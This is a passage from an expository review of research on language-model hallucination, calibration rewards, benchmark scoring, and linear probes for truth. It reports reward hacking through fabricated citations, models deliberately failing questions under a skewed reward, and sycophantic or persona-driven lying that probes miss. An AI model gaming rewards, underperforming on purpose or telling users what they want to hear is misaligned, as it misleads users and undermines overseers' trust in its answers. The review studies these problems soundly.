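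The theorem allows for models that never hallucinate. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it fits its training text badly, so δ is large and the bound is uninformative. The bound is also uninformative when there are as many valid statements as errors, because |V|/|E| is then 1. This happens with a list of claims and their negations. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

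They also estimate how many errors to expect on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The estimate uses an idea from Alan Turing, published by I. J. Good in 1953: the share of observations that have occurred exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model has never seen. The paper concludes that a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

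error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. The "at least 20%" is a fair summary only for very large N. With s = 0.2, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, the formula guarantees about 19% if there are a billion examples but only about 8% if there are a million.

The bound fits the observation that models rarely get capital cities wrong, since the training text mentions nearly all of them many times. It does not explain why models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that most publications are mentioned in several places, so few should count as facts seen once. They suggest that neural networks are poorly suited to storing a list of titles.

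### Whether benchmarks keep models guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on questions that pretraining didn't teach it to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers compare models on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined in June 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors should get 5 or 6.

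This survey supports the claim about how benchmarks grade, at least for the ten it covered. It is weaker evidence that the grading causes hallucinations. The link proposed in the paper is that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models. This is plausible, but the survey didn't measure the effect.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to determine whether models fabricate citations because of incentives or ignorance. The study put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Post-trained models fabricated citations in 56.7% of cases, compared with 4.8% for base models. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. But Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting data, that post-training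 would have the largest effect on questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources. Naboulsi answers the title question "possibly, but not proven", because settling it would require changing the reward during training.

A different objection is that incentives cannot work because the model cannot tell when information is missing. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues this about transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. It reports that adding an external gate, which decided when the model could answer, eliminated false answers. This is good evidence that the gate works, but it doesn't show that models have no ability to tell when information is missing. If the four models on SimpleQA had no information about their own reliability,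 telling them the scoring rule could not have helped them choose which questions to skip. The objection is more convincing as an argument against expecting perfect abstention, which a reward alone is unlikely to produce.

Abstaining also has a drawback, because it can make a model less useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) agrees that abstaining avoids errors, but uses results from the theory of computation to show that in some formal domains, a system that never errs may have to leave a large share of questions unanswered. The two positions are compatible, because a model that refused every question would never hallucinate but would also be useless.

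Kalai and colleagues propose adding stated penalties for errors to existing benchmarks instead of creating more special tests for hallucination. They concede that real users seldom say how confident they want the model to be. A model that abstains well when the prompt states a 3-point penalty for errors may still guess when an ordinary question doesn't indicate how much an error matters.

### Changing only the reward

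The experiment Naboulsi asks for has not been done for citations, but researchers have changed the reward while keeping the questions and answers fixed. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples to make some questions hard to answer. One version of the model earned a point for each right answer and nothing otherwise. The other also stated its confidence, and the researchers subtracted the Brier loss from its reward.

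The point for correctness is essential. With the Brier loss alone, an answer that is 70% likely to be right costs 0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence costs nothing. When the reward includes the point, an answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, is worth

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This grows with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its real confidence in it.

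To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so that zero is perfect:

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
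| Right answers minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The two trained models were about equally accurate on HotpotQA, but only the second gave confidence figures that a user could rely on. The reward was responsible for most of this improvement, although the second model was also told to analyse its uncertainty before giving a figure. When the researchers gave the first model the same instructions, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the second, its error rose to 0.09. The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 percentage points.

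This reward is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that averaging penalty tests over many thresholds produces a proper score. Imagine that a model which states a confidence c sits every test with a threshold t below c and abstains from the rest. If each test has a weight of 2(1 − t), the weighted total comes to

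right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

which is exactly one point for correctness minus the Brier loss.

Tan and colleagues also trained small models with rewards that should go wrong. With the Brier loss or the logarithmic loss alone, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell to almost zero on all four datasets. They then kept the point for correctness but doubled the weight of the Brier loss. Under this reward, an answer with probability p of being correct is worth 2p² − p. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model should deliberately fail questions it would probably get wrong. On a modified HotpotQA like the one above, accuracy was 53.0% on easy questions and 9.6% on hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% after training on correctness alone. Towards the end of training, models under such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But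 the same reward hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to almost zero on another. The formula predicts which behaviour earns the most reward, but not how far a particular training run will move towards it.

Developers can also reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on mathematics problems and other questions, a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

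### Scores on a benchmark that penalises errors

Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones as its main score. A wrong answer therefore has a penalty of 1, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. At one point GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a score of 20, which implies that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less accurate but had the highest score, 33. In a later ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a score of 43, which implies that it answered about 24% wrongly.

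In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a score of 67, so it gets only about 12% of the questions wrong. Models therefore now answer more questions correctly and make fewer errors, even though the questions are harder.

The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, still often guesses when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The figures above imply a rate of about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 (12 out of 21). Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, about 4%. But a model can have a low rate without being useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate at 8%, and a model that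 refused every question would have a rate of zero. If the penalty for each wrong answer were 3 instead of 1, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 43 instead of 67, and a more cautious model might overtake it.

### The answers that settle the score

All of these rules need something to decide whether an answer was right. If an answer key decides, the best confidence to state is the probability that the key will accept the answer, just as the claim classifier's best output was the probability of the label.

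Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers by exact match with a reference answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that exact matching can reject a valid answer that is missing from the list of accepted forms. Random rejections would teach even a well-informed model to understate its confidence, as the random labelling errors described earlier did. Automatic graders can also accept wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as judges sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, which would teach a model to be confident in such solutions. Tan and colleagues likewise warn that marking errors can carry over into a model's confidence.

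Systematic errors in the answer key carry over too. Suppose the key accepts the 50 myths among the earlier 1,000 claims. A model that assigns probability 1 to every answer in the key then has a Brier loss of zero and appears perfectly calibrated. A model that assigns probability 1 to the true answer in every case loses 0.05 per claim on average and appears overconfident. No proper scoring rule can correct this, because each one scores answers against the key. The developer needs outcomes that don't depend on what people believe, such as the later events used to score forecasting models trained on a Brier reward.

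## What a model can learn about truth from predicting text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what the author wrote next, whether or not it was true. It might still learn to tell true statements from false ones if this helped it predict the text, just as predicting an umpire's calls may require working out where the ball went. Telling them apart would help if false statements tended to appear together in the same documents, or if correct answers were easier to predict than competing mistakes. Researchers have tested both ideas on small models trained from scratch.

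### How tracking truth can improve prediction

Someone who begins a web page by saying that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If this is right, a model that recognises the first claim as false can lower its loss by raising the probability of a second false claim.

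To test whether this incentive is enough, the researchers built training data with no other clues, such as style or topic. Each example has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital city of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, the researchers replace both with random attributes.

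Consider how a model that has memorised all the correct attributes should predict the last token when ρ = 0.8. If it ignores whether the first statement was true, it does best by giving the correct attribute about 80% every time and spreading the other 20% over the rest. If it checks the first statement, it can give the correct attribute nearly 100% after a true statement, and spread its probability evenly after a false one. When the number of possible attributes, A, is large, the average losses are

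ignoring the first statement: −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) ln A

checking the first statement: (1 − ρ) ln A

Checking therefore saves the difference, which is known as the binary entropy of ρ:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.8, the saving is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50. It is largest, at 0.69, when half of the examples are true. It falls to 0.06 when 99% are true, because a model that always predicts the truth is then rarely wrong.

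Even this small benefit was enough for a one-layer transformer to learn to separate true statements from false ones when the researchers trained it on data with 512 subjects, in which 99% of the examples were true. Within about 1,000 batches the model had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false first statement. Its internal states began to separate true first statements from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, it became less confident of the correct attribute after a false statement. The separation also emerged when 99.9% of the examples were true, but not when all of them were.

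A mathematical analysis of a simplified version shows how the network can do this. The network retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the first subject and subtracts the attribute stated in the text. If the two match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector (a list of numbers) than if they differ. The network then rescales all vectors to the same length. This enlarges whatever else a short vector contains, including the prediction for the second subject, so the network predicts more confidently after a true statement.

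"True" in this experiment means the attribute that the training data most often give for a subject. The network compares each statement with what it has memorized, which is whatever appeared often. If most pages contained the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the same mechanism would treat a page with the opposite claim as unreliable.

In principle, a model could do better by judging a page's reliability from the accuracy of its other statements. If the pages that deny a popular myth are right about most other subjects, they deserve more weight, much as the Dawid–Skene method gives more weight to labellers who are reliable on other items. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this, because the errors in their data are random and no falsehood becomes popular.

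### Whether falsehoods cluster in real text

The hypothesis also includes a claim about ordinary text, for which the direct evidence is weak. Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-FACT, a collection of articles in which annotators marked whether each event mentioned had happened. Among the events with a definite verdict, 2.09% were marked "certain-false". If these were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false with a probability of 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice that.

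But "certain-false" means that, according to the article, an event did not happen, not that the article is wrong. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-Fact*, told the annotators to judge only from the text. If an article correctly reports that a storm did not reach the coast, the event "reach" is certain-false even though the sentence is true. The figures therefore show that statements about something not happening tend to cluster, but they are little evidence of whether errors do. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the collection as news articles. It consists of Wikipedia documents, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *MAVEN*, and an encyclopedia is a poor source of pages full of false statements.

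The behaviour of pretrained models is better evidence. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, an openly available model, complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences of this kind than after two true ones. The model may have learned from its training text that false statements often appear together, or it may only have continued the pattern in the prompt. Either way, it responded differently to false sentences, although nobody had labelled them as false.

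The two phases of learning are harder to separate in a full-sized model. Ravfogel and colleagues tested versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its training. The share of facts it could complete rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 82% at step 80,000 and 87.5% at the end. Meanwhile, false context increased the model's uncertainty by a growing amount, and probes became better at telling true context from false. These changes began well before the model had finished memorising, perhaps because its training data kept introducing new facts. The researchers found no evidence that rescaling produces the separation in Pythia, so the small network illustrates one way a model could learn to track truth, but larger models may do it differently.

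### What a model learns from contradictory answers

A model might also favour correct answers because errors are harder to predict. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with text containing 5,000 mathematics problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect step-by-step solution in the same format, so neither frequency nor style favoured the correct ones.

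In one version of the text, each incorrect solution contained a random error. In another, the incorrect solutions to each type of problem all followed a single false rule. To measure whether a model preferred the correct solution, Krestnikov listed every incorrect solution that the program generating the errors could have produced for a problem and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible incorrect solutions)

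A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 50%. The table compares this share with the result of the usual test, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one incorrect solution.

| Model size (parameters) | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule | Usual pairwise test, random errors |
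|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

The largest model modestly favored correct solutions over solutions with random errors, but not over solutions that followed a consistent false rule. The shares in the third column are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the largest model's share was 49.3%.

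Small models give some probability to incorrect solutions that were absent from their training data, so the low shares in the second column do not show that these models prefer errors. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no errors at all, the share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. On a second set of problems, the preference for correct solutions over random errors first appeared at 12 million parameters, where it was 57.6%, and it was 59.4% at 86 million.

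The usual pairwise test makes a model's preference for correct solutions look much stronger than it is, because it compares the correct solution with one error at a time. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to the correct solution and 50% to errors as a group. If it can't predict which of 12 possible errors will appear, each error gets only about 4%. The correct solution then has the higher probability in every comparison, even though the model has no overall preference for it.

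Krestnikov had made this mistake in an earlier version of the paper. When the number of false rules went from one to two, the smallest model's score on the pairwise test rose from 47% to 79%, and Krestnikov took this as evidence about why models prefer the truth. But the share was 48% in both cases, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

Correct solutions kept their advantage even when random errors outnumbered them. With four random errors for each correct solution, a model without a preference would give the correct one 20%, and the largest model gave it 36.1%. A consistent false rule, by contrast, wins as soon as it is more common. When 60% of the solutions followed it, the false solution was more probable in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, in 90%. (The pairwise test is fair here, because one rule produces only one incorrect solution per problem.)

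The result for consistent errors also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov trained models on a mixture of genuine Wikipedia paragraphs and paragraphs with fixed substitutions, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, the models assigned a higher probability to the genuine version in only 46% to 49% of cases.

### Whether simplicity or predictability favours correct answers

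Krestnikov's original explanation was that training favours whatever is simplest to describe. A model has to memorise random errors one by one, while correct solutions follow from a few rules. If that explanation is right, more complicated false rules should do worse. Krestnikov tested rules that required a model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, but the correct solution's share did not rise with the number of constants. At 86 million parameters, that share was 55.6% for the simplest rule and between 51% and 53% for the others.

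The 55.6% is also an exception to the main finding, because the model still slightly preferred the correct solution even though the simplest of these rules was a single consistent one. The rule changed only the first multiplication in each problem and left the other steps correct, but Krestnikov has not tested an explanation for the difference.

Another experiment suggests that what matters is whether the model can predict the error. Krestnikov trained larger models, with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, on problems with different ways of choosing the incorrect answer. Except in the case of a single false rule, the share compares the correct answer with the same kind of list, about 17 possible errors per problem. The results for the 474-million-parameter model were:

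| How the incorrect answer was chosen | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a fixed calculation on all the numbers, which the model failed to learn | 54.8% |
| By the last digits of three numbers in the problem | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| By a single false rule | 49.9% |
| No incorrect answers in the training text | 97.2% |

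Errors produced by a fixed calculation that the model could not learn had the same effect as errors chosen at random. The correct answer lost its advantage when a single digit could predict the error. The other sizes showed the same contrast between random errors and errors that one digit predicts.

This does not show that the models came to prefer the predictable errors. When the correct answer was compared only with the error used in the training text, the models still gave it 65.1% of the probability. Its share of the whole list was low because the models also gave probability to the other errors, which could just mean that they were less sure of the correct answer. The training texts for the two conditions also contained different problems. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that training favours correct answers because they are correct, since their advantage depended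 on how the errors were chosen. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

### Popular misconceptions

Popular misconceptions are predictable because many people share them. A model trained on web text should therefore repeat them, and a model that predicts the text better might repeat them more often. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested this in *TruthfulQA* (2021) with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. They call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely given the model's training text.

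TruthfulQA found that the best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. "I don't know" counted as truthful, so the paper also reports how many answers were both true and informative, which was 21% for the model and 87% for the person. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

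This result could partly come from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. For 437 of them, they tested candidates on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. But larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, so the wording alone does not explain the trend.

Newer models have reversed the earlier pattern in which larger models were less truthful. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the team that created the benchmark, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since replaced by stronger models, was probably close to human performance. Base models also seem to improve with size. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that among small base models, those that reason better are less truthful, but above a certain size the two abilities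 improve together.

Post-training explains part of the improvement, because chat models score well above base models of similar general ability. The improvement in base models is harder to explain. They may have learned to tell pages that repeat a superstition from pages that debunk it, as the co-occurrence hypothesis would predict. Their training data may also have included the questions and answers, which have been public since 2021.

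Multiple-choice scores can also mislead because the wording of the options can give away the answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's 2025 update therefore introduced a version with one correct and one incorrect option. Models scored about as well on it as on the original, so they had probably not relied much on such clues. But *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that six surface features, including an answer's length and whether it opens with a negation, still help separate true answers from false ones in the new version.

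Researchers still use the benchmark, for example to test the hallucination detector *CHORD* (2026). A high score shows that a model can reject well-known misconceptions, but it is weaker evidence that the model would reject ones its training text rarely corrects.

A model that can tell what is true from what merely sounds true may not do so reliably. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Olmo 3 saved during pretraining. They gave each version obvious claims marked true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). They then asked it to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

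The obvious claims fit two rules, "mark what is true" and "mark what sounds true". During pretraining, the model seemed to switch suddenly and repeatedly between these rules, although its scores on common tests were stable. In another test in the study, which used sums with a misleading pattern in the answers, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and recovered to 82% within 40 billion tokens of further training. Wen and colleagues suggest that simple patterns and more general methods compete for the network's limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which the model uses. More pretraining therefore does not steadily improve a model's ability to tell what is true from what sounds true.

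### Whether text connects a model to the facts

Some critics think that a model trained only on text cannot distinguish true from false, because it has no contact with what the text describes. The best-known argument for this is a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and begins to answer in place of one of the islanders. It may fool the other islander for a while, but it has never seen anything on land, so Bender and Koller expect more complicated questions to expose it. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) discusses the use of this thought experiment in teaching.

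The argument depends on the view that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, which *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) attributes to Bender and Koller. On this view, a system that receives only words could not learn the relation. If it has not learned what "coconut" means, it is hard to see how it could judge whether a statement about coconuts is true.

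Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, writes that AI systems "cannot make truthful claims" because their architecture and data determine exactly what they output. Rehak adds that truth is not a relevant criterion for their answers. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, makes the weaker claim that models reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but have no reasons of their own for accepting it.

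Rehak is right that the pretraining objective contains no term for truth, but it doesn't follow that the output cannot be true or is true only by luck. A thermometer's reading is fully determined by how it was built and what happens to it, yet it can be accurate because the temperature is one of the things that affects it. A language model's accuracy likewise depends on whether the facts affected its training text. Hila's claim is compatible with this, since a model could be right about most things without being able to justify its answers.

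Other writers reject the octopus argument itself. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) questions whether what can be learned from language is fixed in advance, and holds that a language model could in principle come to understand language much as people do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can map text-only models' internal representations of words onto image models' representations accurately enough to find the matching visual concepts. This suggests that text preserves much of the structure of what it describes. It is weaker evidence that a model learns which particular claims are true, because a model could represent Canberra and Sydney well as cities and still be wrong about which is Australia's capital.

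The dispute over meaning also does not settle whether the octopus could tell reliable messages from unreliable ones. Suppose one islander often misreports the weather, and the other regularly sends a correction. The octopus could learn which reports tend to be followed by corrections, even if it didn't know what rain is.

### Inherited and live correction

Reynolds gives an account of how text comes to carry this kind of information, using fever as an example. People compared how hot patients felt with thermometer readings, calibrated the thermometers and revised their estimates of normal body temperature. The texts they wrote reflect these corrections, so a model trained on the texts benefits from them without measuring anything. Reynolds calls this "derivative answerability", meaning that past corrections against the facts still influence what the model produces.

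A model learns such corrections from text only if its writers were correcting it against the facts. Propaganda can leave equally persistent patterns, but propagandists revise their text to persuade an audience or follow a party line. This matters because Krestnikov's experiments suggest that training does not disfavor a consistent falsehood unless something else in the text makes it less probable.

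Inherited information can be very detailed if the text records everything relevant. Reynolds cites Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers changed this representation, its predicted moves changed too. But the list of moves fully determines the position on the board, while most text leaves out much of what is needed to check it.

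Reynolds therefore predicts that text-only models will do best on subjects that many texts describe consistently, and worst on recent events, obscure sources and new measurements. Reynolds also expects them to preserve general patterns better than exact quotations, titles and author lists. This would help explain why models invent references, which Kalai and colleagues' bound for facts seen once does not explain well. Reynolds proposes experiments to test the account but has not yet run them on real systems.

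Live correction is different, because it requires that a new error can still be found and fixed. Reynolds gives five conditions for this:

- Information about the relevant facts reaches the system.
- The system can detect that its output conflicts with them.
- The check does not simply repeat the original error.
- The conflict is specific enough to show what should change.
- The system can make the change in time.

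A thermometer with a separate fault monitor may meet the first four conditions, but if the people in charge ignore every alert, it fails the fifth and the error remains.

A text-only model fails the first condition for anything that happens after its training ends. If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, the model would still name Canberra, however well it had learned to separate true from false in its training text. It could revise its answer if a user told it about the change, but unless the system stored the correction, the next user would get the old answer.

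## Whether a signal for truth can be read from a model's internal states

A model's output is an unreliable guide to what it has learned about a claim. On the MASK benchmark, for instance, models under pressure often contradict the answers they give to neutral questions. But if a model has learned to separate true statements from false ones, the numbers it computes while reading should differ between the two in some regular way. Researchers look for that difference with a probe, a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. A probe that worked on every kind of claim would let developers check a model's statements without relying on its answers.

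### How to build a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual procedure:

1. Collect statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and label each one true or false.
2. Give each statement to the language model and record its internal state at one layer, at the final full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and its state at each of them is a list of 4,096 numbers.
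3. Subtract the average state, which leaves what is distinctive about each statement.
4. Train a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, to give true statements high totals and false ones low totals.
5. Test the classifier on statements it was not trained on, including statements about other topics.

The classifier turns the total into a probability:

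P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h − μ)))

Here h is the recorded state, μ is the average state and w is the list of weights. A total of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. The weights define a line in the space of possible states, which researchers call a truth direction. The language model's parameters stay fixed, so only the probe learns from the labels.

A classifier with thousands of numbers to choose from can easily find a combination that separates its training statements for reasons unrelated to truth, so tests on other topics are more informative. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1 and a useless one 0.5. A value near 0 means the classifier separates the statements well but gives the false ones higher scores.

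### Early results and the trouble with "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on models' internal states to predict whether statements were true. That year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a linear classifier was enough to separate true statements from false ones, and that a classifier trained on one set of statements still worked on other sets.

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's failed in basic ways. A probe trained on plain statements did not work on the same statements with "not" added. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Marks and Tegmark thought such failures suggested that a probe may have learned "other features that correlate with truth" in its training data.

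Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about which country a city is in. From layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B onwards, these probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they marked the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A probe would make this mistake if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds of statement well.

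Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the same reversal in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Combining it with a second direction, fitted to negated statements, raised the AUROC on negated statements to 0.954. The model's internal states therefore did contain the information needed to judge negated statements, but the first direction missed it because its training examples could be classified without it.

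Developers can therefore solve the problem of negation with better examples and a suitable layer. Statements that take several steps to check are harder. Poulis and colleagues also tested arithmetic and counting claims, such as that exactly two cities in a list of five are in Germany. The signal for these statements appeared only in later layers, and truth directions were reliable mainly for facts the model could recall. Asking the model to assess whether the statement was correct also changed the direction, so a probe built with one prompt may not work with another.

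### Whether the wording gives the answer away

The wording of the statements is the simplest feature that might correlate with truth. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training classifiers only on short sequences of letters and words from the text and comparing them with Marks and Tegmark's published probes.

On two datasets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the text classifier told true from false 97% to 99% of the time from wording alone. A high probe score on those datasets is therefore little evidence of a signal for truth inside the model. On most of the other datasets, the text classifier's accuracy was close to chance.

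The comparison is more revealing when the classifier has to move to a new topic. After training on the two number datasets, the text classifier was right about 49% of Spanish–English translations, while the probes were right about 97%. Garg expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over wording that the probe achieves:

(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

Text classifiers trained on plain and negated statements about cities also did no better than chance on negated statements about translations, where the probes scored between 96% and 99%. This is good evidence that the probes don't merely pick up phrasing. They may still be detecting something else that correlates with truth, because a correct translation is also familiar, widely accepted and common in the training text.

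### How far a truth direction transfers

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) went beyond plain facts about cities, numbers and translations. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statements, whose truth depended on definitions, observation, logic, a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

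The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. To study sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the other test, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so the researchers counted true statements as lies.

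These failures have more than one possible explanation. A model that switches answers after hearing from a supposed expert may be flattering the user, but it may also be treating the expert's opinion as evidence, in which case there is no lie to detect. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers in a conversation and kept it fixed. After the user spoke again, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. With the dishonest persona, the labels are reversed, so a probe that responded only to literal truth would score near 0. A score close to 0.5 suggests that the instruction disturbed the signal.

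Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of statement together, and it performed well on each kind. They conclude that some directions in a model separate true from false for nearly every kind of statement, that others do so only for particular kinds, and that a probe trained on one kind finds a mixture of the two. This explains why earlier researchers reported both impressive transfer and complete failure. It also means that a probe can fail on a new kind of lie without warning, even though a better direction exists.

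The researchers could predict transfer almost perfectly from the angle between two probes' directions, provided that they measured it in a particular way. The model's state has 8,192 numbers, but the statements varied along fewer than 100 directions, and an ordinary angle gives equal weight to all the rest. They therefore used

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the two probes' weights and Σ describes how the states of the test statements vary together. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary angle.

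The result is not very surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. The result means that a probe does well on a dataset if its scores resemble those of a probe trained on that dataset. A developer needs labelled examples of the new kind of lie to calculate this correlation, and so cannot use it to predict whether a probe will catch a kind of lie for which nobody has collected examples.

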